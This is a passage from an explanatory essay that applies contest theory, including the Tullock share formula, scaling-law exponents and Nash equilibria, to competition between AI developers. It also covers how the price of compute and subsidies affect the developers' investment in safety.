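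Comparing two laboratories by loss is harder still because, as Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the data set and on how a model splits text into pieces. The published losses are 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI measured the latter on its own code. Putting the reciprocals of those losses into the share formula would give Anthropic a meaningless 76 percent chance.

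Benchmark indices put both companies on one scale, but the scale has no true zero. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales a mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the main capabilities index, but any other pair of numbers would have worked. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own model in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The share formula turns those scores into a 50.4 percent chance for Anthropic. Subtracting 170 from both scores is just as legitimate, and it raises Anthropic's chance to 59 percent.

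### Ratings that do fit the formula

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, have no true zero. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that adding the same number to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. The share formula still works if each rating is first converted to a playing strength. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a player with rating R has a strength of 10^(R/400), and its chance of beating an opponent is its share of their combined strength. Statisticians call this two-competitor version of the formula the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 100 points to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the shares stay the same.

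The same method partly works for benchmark indices. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the odds that a model answers a given question correctly grow exponentially with its ability score, so a difference in scores corresponds to a ratio of odds. To convert these into odds of winning a race, a modeller must decide how many points double a developer's strength. No benchmark can determine that number, because it depends on the race. If it is ten, Fable 5.2's three-point lead gives Anthropic a 55 percent chance of winning. If it is three, the chance is 67 percent.

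Research speed would be the most natural measure. It has a true zero, and on the discovery account of the formula, a laboratory that works twice as fast has twice the chance of a breakthrough on any given day. Jensen and colleagues hint at this reading in a footnote, where they connect their power law to the "ideas production function" of growth economics. In that function, performance is the proportional rate at which a stock of knowledge grows.

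Outsiders can seldom observe that speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI carries out and how the company allocates compute. These figures do not measure speed, because a laboratory where AI does most of the work could still be slow.

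### What do scaling laws imply for β?

Jensen and colleagues justify the power law by citing scaling laws, which are regularities in how neural networks improve with size, data and compute. The studies they cite for it date from 2017 to 2021, and several of them measured loss. The typical law has the form

L = L_∞ + A C^(−a)

where C is compute, A is a constant and L_∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. So the laws can be very accurate. The trouble is in the exponents, which are small and depend on how the researcher treats the floor.

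If the law leaves the floor out, the exponent is about 0.03 for large training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, which also reads a value of 0.048 off a graph in earlier work. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, working at Meta, subtract the floor and find 0.091. The two approaches are easier to reconcile than they look. Differentiating the law shows that one percent more compute lowers total loss by

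a × (L − L_∞) / L percent

If 40 percent of the loss lies above the floor, an exponent of 0.091 for that part appears as an exponent of 0.036 for the total loss. The apparent exponent shrinks further as a model approaches the floor, so one divided by total loss does not follow a true power law. Floors are also hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results for six models of different sizes and found that ignoring the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

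If a modeller defines performance as one divided by the loss above the floor, then β is 0.091, and a developer that outspends its rival 10 to 1 wins 55 percent of the time.

The results are very different for board games. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the game of Hex. Each tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points, within the range where more compute helped. On the chess scale, strength therefore rises with compute to the power 500/400, so β is 1.25 and a player with 10 times a rival's compute wins 95 percent of games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) also found power laws in playing strength for Connect Four and Pentago.

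Jones reports that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of games, and compares this to a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This model is Fullerton and McAfee's research tournament with β = 1. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until other games confirm it. Extra compute made no difference at either end of the range. Below a certain amount, the programs played no better than chance, and once they played perfectly, they could not improve. A race to build AI might have a similar lower threshold, which a power law would not capture.

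Both sets of results are scaling laws, and they imply that a developer that outspends its rival 10 to 1 has a chance of winning anywhere from about 52 to 95 percent. They support a smooth curve over the range that researchers have tested. They don't establish how much a lower loss helps a developer compete, and β depends on that. A typical example in Jensen and colleagues' model sets β at 0.5, which is several times the exponents for loss and well below the one for Hex. That value is reasonable to explore, but the experiments they cite don't single it out.

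### Better algorithms

Productivity may matter as much as budgets. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, 机器之心 reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both men co-wrote the 2020 study of language models that Jensen and colleagues cite for their power law.

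Researchers often express such efficiency as a multiple of compute. A developer that gets the same result as its rival from a third of the compute effectively has three times the compute, which multiplies its B by 3^β. If β = 0.5 and the two have equal budgets, it wins 63 percent of the time. If the rival spends three times as much, the race is even.

Other advantages, such as a better product built on the same model, raise performance directly. A rival needs more compute to offset them when β is small. To offset a 10 percent lead in B, it must multiply its investment by 1.1^(1/β), which means 21 percent more compute if β = 0.5 and nearly seven times as much if β = 0.05.

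An advance raises a developer's chance of winning only if it stays private, so each developer has a reason to keep its methods secret. Pachocki acknowledges that even OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

In practice, B and X are hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses algorithms that help more at larger scales. In its invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Efficiency over that range grows roughly as compute to the power 0.11, so an analyst who ignored the effect would credit the larger developer with better algorithms when its only advantage was more compute. The measured β would be about 11 percent higher than the underlying one.

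Investment also raises productivity. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The compute in a single training run is therefore a poor measure of X. A developer that spends heavily on experiments and then trains a cheap, efficient model will seem to have a small budget and a high B, even though its spending on experiments raised B.

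## How much will each developer invest?

More compute raises a developer's chance of winning, but each extra unit costs money and helps less than the one before. A developer that maximises its expected profit stops adding compute when another unit would cost as much as it is worth. That point depends on what its rivals invest, so all the developers' investments have to be worked out together, as a Nash equilibrium.

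Leave safety and disasters aside for now. Suppose that n equally productive developers compete for a prize V, that compute costs c per unit, and that β = 1. If a developer invests X and its rivals invest Y between them, it expects

V × X / (X + Y) − cX

One more unit of compute raises its chance of winning by Y / (X + Y)², so the best investment satisfies

V × Y / (X + Y)² = c

Economists call this the first-order condition. When all the developers invest the same amount, Y equals (n − 1)X, and the solution is

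X = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

With V = 100 and c = 1, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each developer spends less as the field grows, yet total spending rises. In the raffle, an extra ticket makes every other ticket less likely to win, including those the buyer already holds. With two equal developers, half of the existing tickets belong to the buyer, so much of the damage falls on itself. With five, only a fifth of them do. Buying is therefore more attractive in a larger field, and the developers keep buying until the total is higher. Since Y / (X + Y) is the rivals' combined chance, 1 − q, the first-order condition can also be written as

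total spending = V × (1 − q)

where q is any one developer's chance. The total can approach the value of the prize but never reach it. Going from five developers to ten adds only 10 to total spending while doubling the number of developers who share it, so each spends much less.

The price of compute does not affect how much money the developers spend. If it halves, each buys twice as much compute for the same money, and the chances stay where they were. A prize worth twice as much, on the other hand, doubles everyone's spending. (People in laboratory contests tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount.)

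### When one developer has lower costs

One laboratory may pay less for chips than another, or have algorithms that get more performance out of each chip. With β = 1, a unit of performance costs c/B, so doubling productivity B has the same effect as halving the price of compute c. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the contest for any number of competitors with different costs and prize values. It shows that each competitor's effort depends on its cost divided by the value it puts on winning, so a developer that values the prize twice as much competes like one with half the cost.

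Let c_i now be developer i's cost per unit of performance, and P the total performance of all developers. The first-order condition becomes V(1 − q_i) / P = c_i, which gives

q_i = 1 − c_i P / V

The chances of the n developers that take part must add up to one, so

P = (n − 1)V / (c_1 + ... + c_n)

Suppose two developers have costs of 1 and 2 per unit of performance. Total performance is then V/3. The first developer produces 2V/9 of it and the second produces V/9, so their chances of winning are 2/3 and 1/3. The second pays twice as much per unit, so each spends 2V/9. After subtracting this from their expected winnings, the first has a profit of 4V/9 and the second has V/9.

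Developer i's expected profit is always V q_i², so a developer with twice the chance of winning expects four times the profit. Two rivals that value the prize equally spend the same amount in equilibrium, whatever their costs, so equal budgets don't show that two laboratories are equally likely to win. With a prize of 100, these two spend 44.4 in total, compared with 50 if their costs were equal, because both have less reason to spend when the race is lopsided.

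### When a developer stays out

A developer with high enough costs does best to invest nothing. At zero investment its chance is zero, and the first unit of performance would raise that chance by 1/P, where P is what the others already have. It stays out if that unit costs at least as much as it would bring in, which means c_i ≥ V/P. Substituting the total for k active rivals gives the condition

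c_i ≥ (sum of the k rivals' costs) / (k − 1)

The condition does not depend on the prize, so a more valuable prize does not bring in a developer whose costs are too high. With two rivals the denominator is 1, so the third developer stays out when its cost is at least the sum of its rivals' costs. If the rivals' costs are 1 and 2, the third takes part only if its cost is below 3. At a cost of 2.5, it wins only 9 percent of the time and expects a profit of less than 1 percent of the prize.

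The condition gets stricter as the number of rivals grows. A newcomer's costs can be up to 100 percent higher than its rivals' if it faces two equal rivals, 25 percent higher if it faces five, and 11 percent higher if it faces ten.

At least two developers always invest, though. If only one did, it could cut its investment to almost nothing and still win, and a rival could then enter with a small investment. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) states the matching result for competitors who have equal costs but value the prize differently: the contest has exactly one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and at least two competitors always take part in it.

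All of this assumes that a developer can start small. A developer that must first hire a team and build a data centre has a fixed cost, and it will enter only if its expected profit covers that cost. With n equal developers, each expects a profit of V/n² before the fixed cost, so at most five will enter if the fixed cost is 4 percent of the prize, and at most ten if it is 1 percent.

### How a developer responds to its rivals

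Solving the first-order condition for X gives a developer's best response, meaning its most profitable investment for each level of rival investment:

X = √(VY/c) − Y

With V = 100 and c = 1, a developer whose rival invests 1 should invest 9. The best response rises to 21 when the rival invests 9 and to 25 when the rival invests 25. It then falls to 21 when the rival invests 49, to 9 when the rival invests 81, and to zero once the rival invests 100. On a graph, the best response rises steeply from zero, peaks where the two investments are equal, and then declines slowly.

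The peak comes at equality because extra investment adds the most probability in a close race. If the underdog invests a little more, the race becomes closer and the favourite has more reason to spend, whereas a little more investment by the favourite widens the gap and gives the underdog less reason to spend. In the example with costs of 1 and 2, the favourite responds to one extra unit of performance from the underdog by adding about half a unit. The underdog responds to an extra unit from the favourite by cutting back about a quarter of a unit.

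These responses matter when one side can commit before the other decides, for example by signing a long contract for a data centre. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) finds that a favourite that can do so commits to more effort than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and an underdog commits to less. In the same example, with a prize of 100 and simultaneous choices, the favourite has a performance of 22.2 and the underdog 11.1. If the favourite moves first, its best choice is 50, which is just enough to make the underdog stay out, and its profit rises from 44.4 to 50.

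If the underdog moves first, it invests only 12.5, because a smaller investment provokes a smaller response. The favourite then invests 18.75. The underdog's profit rises from 11.1 to 12.5 and the favourite's from 44.4 to 56.25, so both prefer this order to moving at the same time. Total spending falls from 44.4 to about 31. The underdog does worst when the favourite announces its budget first.

Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proves that committing to an investment before one's rivals doesn't raise profit in a contest between two equal competitors, but does when there are more than two. If three equal developers compete for a prize of 100 and choose their investments at the same time, each invests 22.2 and makes a profit of 11.1. If one moves first, it should invest 37.5. The other two then invest 18.75 each, and the first developer's profit rises to 12.5. In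 a race between several similar laboratories, each therefore has a reason to announce a large investment before the others do.

Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested these predictions in the laboratory and found partial support for them. Favourites that moved first committed more than the Nash amount, and underdogs often but not always chose the best response.

### Other returns to investment

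When β is not 1, one percent more investment raises a developer's chance by β(1 − q) percent of its value. At the best investment, the extra winnings just cover the extra cost, so

spending = β × q(1 − q) × V

With n equal developers competing for a prize worth V, each spends β(n − 1)V/n². If two developers compete for a prize of 100, each spends 12.5 if β = 0.5 and 25 if β = 1. Uncertainty about β therefore makes spending uncertain too. If β is 0.091, Meta's exponent for the part of a language model's loss that compute can remove, two equal developers would together spend less than 5 percent of the prize. If β is 1.25, the exponent for playing strength in Hex, they would spend 62.5 percent.

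There is a limit to how high β can go. The formula gives each developer an expected profit of

V/n − β(n − 1)V/n²

which is negative when β is above n/(n − 1). A developer would then do better to invest nothing, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. The limit is 2 for two developers, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. If AI had the same returns as Hex, five equal developers would spend the whole prize between them, and six could not all invest the same amount in equilibrium.

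Beyond the limit, the outcome depends on the number of developers. With three equal developers, β = 1.6 and a prize of 100, there is an equilibrium in which two developers invest 40 each and the third stays out because any investment would lose it money on average. The model does not determine which developer stays out.

Something similar can happen below the limit. At β = 1.4, there is an equilibrium in which all three developers invest 31.1 each and make a small profit, and another in which two invest 35 each and the third invests nothing. Which one occurs depends on what the developers expect each other to do. This can't happen when β is at or below 1, because a developer's first unit of investment is then always the most productive, so it can profit from a small investment.

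### Why two developers might randomise

With two equal developers, β = 3 and a prize worth 100, the formula gives an investment of 75 each, but this is not an equilibrium. Each developer expects to lose 25 and could avoid the loss by investing nothing. If one did, the other would want to cut its investment to almost nothing, and the first would then want to invest again. Tullock took seriously the possibility that rivals might together spend more than the prize is worth, and other economists discussed it for years.

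The developers can reach an equilibrium only by choosing their budgets at random, so that neither can predict the other's. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed that such an equilibrium exists for every exponent above 2, and that its average total spending never exceeds the prize. Spending can't exceed the prize on average because each developer can avoid a loss by investing nothing, so neither expects a loss in equilibrium. Their combined expected profit, which equals the prize minus their average total spending, therefore can't be negative.

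The correction also helped explain the results of a laboratory experiment in which subjects competed for an $8 prize with an exponent of 3. The old formula predicted that they would spend $6 each on average, but they spent $3.34. In the true equilibrium, the average is at most $4.

*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that a developer picks its budget at random from infinitely many separate amounts, which get closer together near zero. With an exponent of 3 and a prize of 100, it invests about 60 with probability 79 percent, about 14 with probability 14 percent, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. Ewerhart attributes the gaps between these amounts to the disadvantage of being "halfhearted". An investment of 35 would be too small to compete with a rival that invested 60, and wastefully large against one that invested 14. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium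 in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) proves that the two-player contest has only one equilibrium of this kind.

In this example the developers together spend 100 on average, which equals the prize, so neither expects a profit. But about 63 percent of the time both invest 60, for a total of 120. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation*, found that when the highest bidder always wins, the chance of such overspending is 50 percent with two competitors and falls toward 44 percent as their number grows. Overspending by an industry therefore does not prove that anyone in it has miscalculated.

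A race on several fronts can also lead developers to randomise their budgets, even with β = 1 on each front. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two equal rivals who fight several battles, each under the share formula, with the prize going to whoever wins the majority. With six battles and the prize split equally in a tie, each rival spends 15/32 of the prize. With seven, the first-order condition gives 35/64 each, which is more than the half of the prize that each can expect to win, so no equilibrium with fixed budgets exists. If the AI race will be decided by who wins a majority of many separate technical contests, we should expect budgets to be higher and harder to predict than the single-contest formula suggests.

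The equilibrium has an explicit solution when the competitors are equal, when β = 1 or when there are only two competitors. For unequal costs and other values of β, Ewerhart's *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* (2026) proves that in general no formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the equilibrium, though a computer can often find it numerically. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method for deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists, and for computing it, provided that only a few competitors have exponents between 1 and 2. The hard cases are therefore those in which many developers have moderately increasing returns.

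### Will only a few teams compete?

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, claim that the number of teams racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities comparable to a human's, will probably never be very large. They call their model an all-pay contest, because losers pay for their investment too. The name resembles that of the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins for certain, but their rule is a variant of the share formula. With two teams, team i's chance of winning is

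a_i × x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j)

where x_i is its investment and x_j is the other team's. The ceiling a_i, which is at most 1, is the highest chance the team's technology allows. The constant b_i represents the difficulty of the research and makes it possible that nobody succeeds. Setting a_i = 1 and b_i = 0 for both teams gives the share formula with β = 1.

Naudé and Dimitri prove that only the team with the strongest combination of technology and costs will invest. Several teams invest only if they are exactly tied. This contradicts the result that at least two competitors are always active. The results differ because, in Naudé and Dimitri's main model, each team maximises its chance of winning, subject only to not losing money on average, so it keeps investing until its expected profit is zero.

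Suppose that the prize is 100, both teams have a = 1 and b = 10, and their costs are 1 and 2. The stronger team breaks even when the two teams' total investment is 90, and the weaker team breaks even when it is 40. The stronger team therefore invests 90, and its rival can't enter without making a loss. The rival would stay out even if its cost were 1.01.

Changing what the teams want, while keeping the same formula for their chances, changes the result:

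| What the teams maximise | Stronger team wins | Weaker team wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise their chance of winning | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The stronger maximises profit, the weaker its chance | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Both maximise profit | 59% | 17% | 24% |

Naudé and Dimitri analyse the second case and conclude that both teams may then compete, because a team that cares about profit invests less and doesn't deter its rival. So the prediction that one team will drive out the rest depends on the strongest team being willing to give up its entire profit for a better chance of winning. Some heads of AI companies may be willing to do that to build AGI first, but their investors probably aren't.

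The empirical support is also weak. Naudé and Dimitri estimate that there are about half a dozen serious contenders, and cite American patent applications, in which Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead. But unless there is an exact tie, their model predicts only one contender, so this estimate is evidence against it. Patent applications also didn't reliably show which developers would matter, since OpenAI was not among the three leaders and Anthropic did not yet exist.

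The field may stay small whatever the strongest team wants. Profit-maximising developers stay out if their costs are too far above their rivals' or if the fixed cost of entry is too high. When returns are above 1, there may be room for only two or three developers. Naudé and Dimitri think having few teams is good for safety, but whether they are right depends on how rivals affect the risk of disaster.

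They also recommend taxing AI to make the race less attractive. In their model, a tax on the prize lowers the investment at which every team breaks even, and a 90 percent tax in the example above would keep both teams out. Under the plain share formula with profit-maximising developers, the same tax would cut everyone's spending by 90 percent but leave their chances of winning unchanged. A developer would drop out only if its remaining profit no longer covered its fixed costs.

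## What does the formula imply for safety and for the price of compute?

A developer has to decide how to divide its compute between safety and performance. Safety work does not raise its chance of winning, but a disaster eliminates the prize, so even a selfish developer spends some compute on safety. Jensen and colleagues built their model to find out how much it spends, and whether cheaper compute makes the race safer.

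### Safety as something developers buy

In Jensen and colleagues' model each developer buys X_p units of compute for performance and X_s units for safety, both at price c. Performance is p = B X_p^β as before, and safety is

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The probability of avoiding one is s / (1 + s), so if s = 3, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75 percent. A is the developer's productivity in safety work, and α is the percentage increase in s from one percent more safety compute.

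The exponent θ describes the tradeoff between safety and performance, which Trager and others had modelled earlier. One percent more performance lowers s by θ percent if safety spending stays the same. When θ is zero, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one, and when θ is negative, more powerful systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues think a negative θ could occur where the market rewards only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

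They consider two assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In their main case any developer can, and the risks are independent, so the probability of a safe outcome is

σ = s_1/(1 + s_1) × ... × s_n/(1 + s_n)

Two developers that are each 75 percent safe then give a safe outcome only 56 percent of the time. In the other case only the winner can cause a disaster, so the same two developers give a safe outcome 75 percent of the time. The first assumption suits systems that could do harm while still in the laboratory, and the second suits a technology that becomes dangerous only once somebody has finished it. (In some other models the most reckless developer sets the risk for everybody.)

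With independent risks and a prize of 1, developer i's expected payoff is σ q_i − (1 − σ) d_i minus the cost of its compute, where d_i is its loss from a disaster. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the first term becomes q_i × s_i/(1 + s_i), and σ in the second term becomes the average of the developers' safety probabilities, weighted by their chances of winning.

### Two equal developers

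Take two equal developers with independent risks, α = β = 1, θ = 0 and A = B = 1. A disaster costs them nothing beyond the lost prize, and compute costs 0.05 per unit. Each unit of compute then buys one unit of safety or one unit of performance, and developer 1 expects

s_1/(1 + s_1) × s_2/(1 + s_2) × p_1/(p_1 + p_2) − 0.05(s_1 + p_1)

One more unit of safety raises the first fraction by 1/(1 + s_1)². In equilibrium each wins half the time, so the first-order condition for safety is

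1/(1 + s_1)² × s_2/(1 + s_2) × 1/2 = 0.05

Setting s_1 = s_2 = s gives s/(1 + s)³ = 0.1, so s is about 1.42. The equation has another solution near 0.15, but there both developers would lose money and would rather invest nothing. At s = 1.42, each developer has a 59 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and the outcome is safe about 35 percent of the time.

Now suppose the two developers choose their safety levels together to maximise their combined payoff, and leave performance as it was. An extra unit of safety then protects the whole prize instead of one developer's half, so the 1/2 drops out of the condition, leaving s/(1 + s)³ = 0.05. This gives an s of about 2.85 and a chance of a safe outcome of about 55 percent.

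The gap between 35 and 55 percent comes from the shared risk. Each developer pays for all of its own safety work, but half of the benefit goes to its rival. *Safety and performance with competing managers* therefore calls safety a public good and notes that each developer has an incentive to free-ride on the other's precautions.

The contest itself does not reduce safety in this example. If a government split the prize equally regardless of the developers' performance, each would still have half the prize at stake and would still choose 1.42. The gap closes if only the winner can cause a disaster. The condition then becomes 1/(1 + s)² × 1/2 = 0.05, so s is about 2.16 and the outcome is safe 68 percent of the time. Choosing together would not change this, because each developer's precautions protect only its own winnings. A disaster cost would reopen the gap, because the winner's disaster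 would then hurt the loser too.

With independent risks, an agreement on safety alone would not help the developers, even if both kept to it. Greater safety makes the prize more likely to be paid, so they compete harder for it. At the joint safety level, each developer would raise its spending on performance from 8.6 to 13.7 percent of the prize, and its profit of about 1.5 percent would become a loss of about half a percent. To gain from the agreement, they would have to limit performance as well.

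### When stronger systems are harder to make safe

With θ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, s equals X_s/X_p. In equilibrium each developer buys twice as much compute for safety as for performance, which gives s = 2 and a safe outcome 44 percent of the time.

Suppose both developers now halve their performance. Each still wins half the time, but s doubles to 4 and the chance of a safe outcome rises to 64 percent. Neither will do this alone, because its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 33 percent. Here the contest does lower safety, because the developers' efforts to get ahead cancel out while making both systems harder to secure. At θ = 0, the same cut would save money without changing the risk.

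Better algorithms have a similar effect. The companion post shows that when θ = 0, raising both developers' productivity B raises performance and leaves safety unchanged. In the example with θ = 1, doubling B for both lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 44 to 38 percent, although neither developer's chance of winning changes. Better safety methods (a higher A) raise safety in the post's examples, but they also raise performance, because developers put more effort into winning a prize they are more likely to receive.

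The share of the danger that comes from the contest rather than from shared risk depends on the model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, faster research adds to the hazard. The contest explains 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

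### When does dearer compute make the race safer?

Jensen and colleagues' first claim concerns identical developers. A higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β

Suppose that compute becomes cheaper and a developer buys k times as much for both safety and performance. The extra safety compute multiplies s by k^α, while the higher performance multiplies it by k^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by k^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ is above α/β. In that case s falls, because the extra safety work doesn't keep up with the added capability.

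The table applies this to the two equal developers, with α = β = 1, so the threshold is θ = 1. It shows the probability of a safe outcome when the price of compute falls to a fifth of its original level.

| Tradeoff θ | Compute costs 0.05 | Compute costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 72% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 63% | 60% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because differences between rows depend on the units of performance. In this example, cheap compute more than doubles the chance of a safe outcome when there is no tradeoff, but lowers it by only a few points when the tradeoff is strong.

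Nobody knows which row describes AI. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They cite a 2022 study as an example that might favour cheap compute. In that study, language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as model size increased. This result bears on α and β but does not measure θ, which would require knowing how much harder each gain in capability makes the safety work.

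In a second model, the answer also depends on the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a fixed stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster changes sign at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its research. A tax on compute could therefore increase the risk of disaster when there are few firms, even if it would reduce that risk when there are many.

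In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 paper, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone does not look especially promising as a way to improve safety. He expects more from conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. The example with θ = 2 supports this view. Cutting the price of all compute to a fifth lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 63 to 60 percent, but the same discount on safety compute alone raises it to 69 percent. Limiting the discount to safety compute would be difficult because the same chips are also used for other work, so somebody would have to check what developers use them for.

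### Giving one developer cheaper compute

The second claim is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome as likely as one wants, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The subsidised developer then has no serious rival, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

The case α = β = θ = A = B = 1 shows how large the subsidy has to be and why the disaster cost matters. With independent risks and no disaster cost, the first-order conditions reduce to

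s_i = 1 / (1 − q_i)

so a developer is safer the more likely it is to win.

| Rival's compute price, as a multiple of the favoured developer's | Favoured developer wins | Favoured developer avoids disaster | Rival avoids disaster | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 71% | 62% | 45% |
| 11 | 80% | 83% | 56% | 46% |
| 47 | 90% | 91% | 53% | 48% |

The subsidy makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful, and these effects nearly cancel out. Even if the favoured developer's compute were almost free, the chance of a safe outcome would not exceed 50 percent. A rival with almost no hope of winning has very little to lose from a disaster. If a disaster would also harm the rival, it has a reason to stay safe even when it can't win, and when θ is above zero it can stay safe with little sacrifice by building a weaker system.

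Jensen and colleagues state the second claim for both disaster assumptions, but with independent risks it holds only if θ is also positive. At θ = 0, a weaker system is no safer, so all of the rival's safety has to come from spending, and the rival will never spend more than it has at stake. With the earlier numbers and a loss from disaster equal to the prize, the rival stops at s = 3.5, and the chance of a safe outcome cannot exceed 78 percent, however cheap the other developer's compute becomes.

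Jensen and colleagues find that, unless θ is low, subsidizing one developer's compute reduces safety at first and increases it only when the subsidy becomes very large. According to Jensen's summary, safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small advantage, because developers who are behind may then trade safety for performance to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. These results support the mechanism that makes small subsidies risky, although an experiment like this can't show how a company's board would act.

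### Whom should a subsidy go to?

If a government or a cloud provider can't afford an overwhelming subsidy, it has to choose a recipient. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one with twice the other's productivity B, and halve the price of compute for one or both.

Under independent risks, which developer to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls further behind and cuts corners, so it is better to subsidise the weaker one. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and the weaker one would keep cutting corners even with a subsidy. Subsidising the stronger one eases the pressure on it, so it can spend more on safety. At the highest plotted values of θ, subsidising the stronger developer is still better than subsidising the weaker one or both, but giving no subsidy is best.

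If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. This includes every case where stronger systems are harder to make safe.

The fourth claim supports subsidising the more cautious developer, but only under certain conditions. In this claim, developers disagree about A, and the cautious one believes that A is low, so that safety takes a lot of work. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidising the cautious developer is safer, because a rival who thinks safety is trivially easy will spend little of the subsidy on it. But if the rival is only moderately overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer. The claim also fails under independent risks, where an overconfident developer can cause a disaster even if it loses.

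Caution can also mean that a developer expects to suffer more from a disaster, so its d is higher. Jensen and colleagues find that under many parameter values it is then better to subsidise the less cautious developer. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival takes more risks to keep up. If the rival gets it, the rival has less reason to race, and the cautious developer doesn't sacrifice much safety in response. In one example, where one developer's d is twice the other's, this holds at every value of θ they plot. When they make safety work ten times as productive and halve B, subsidising the more cautious developer becomes better at high values of θ.

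Whether a policy of backing the most responsible laboratory would work therefore depends on what makes that laboratory responsible, and on facts about the technology that no government could measure today. The model assumes that every developer values winning and cares about safety only because it would lose something in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

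### Evidence for the claims

The four claims rest on numerical results rather than proofs, because the equations have no convenient solution in general. Jensen and colleagues use a program that starts with a guess at what each developer buys, replaces each choice with the best response to the others, and repeats until nothing changes. The procedure isn't guaranteed to settle, though they report that it works well in practice. They solve the model at many combinations of parameter values and accept a claim if it holds at all of them. The paper describes the results as robust observations about the model's behaviour, but a claim could still fail at untested values.

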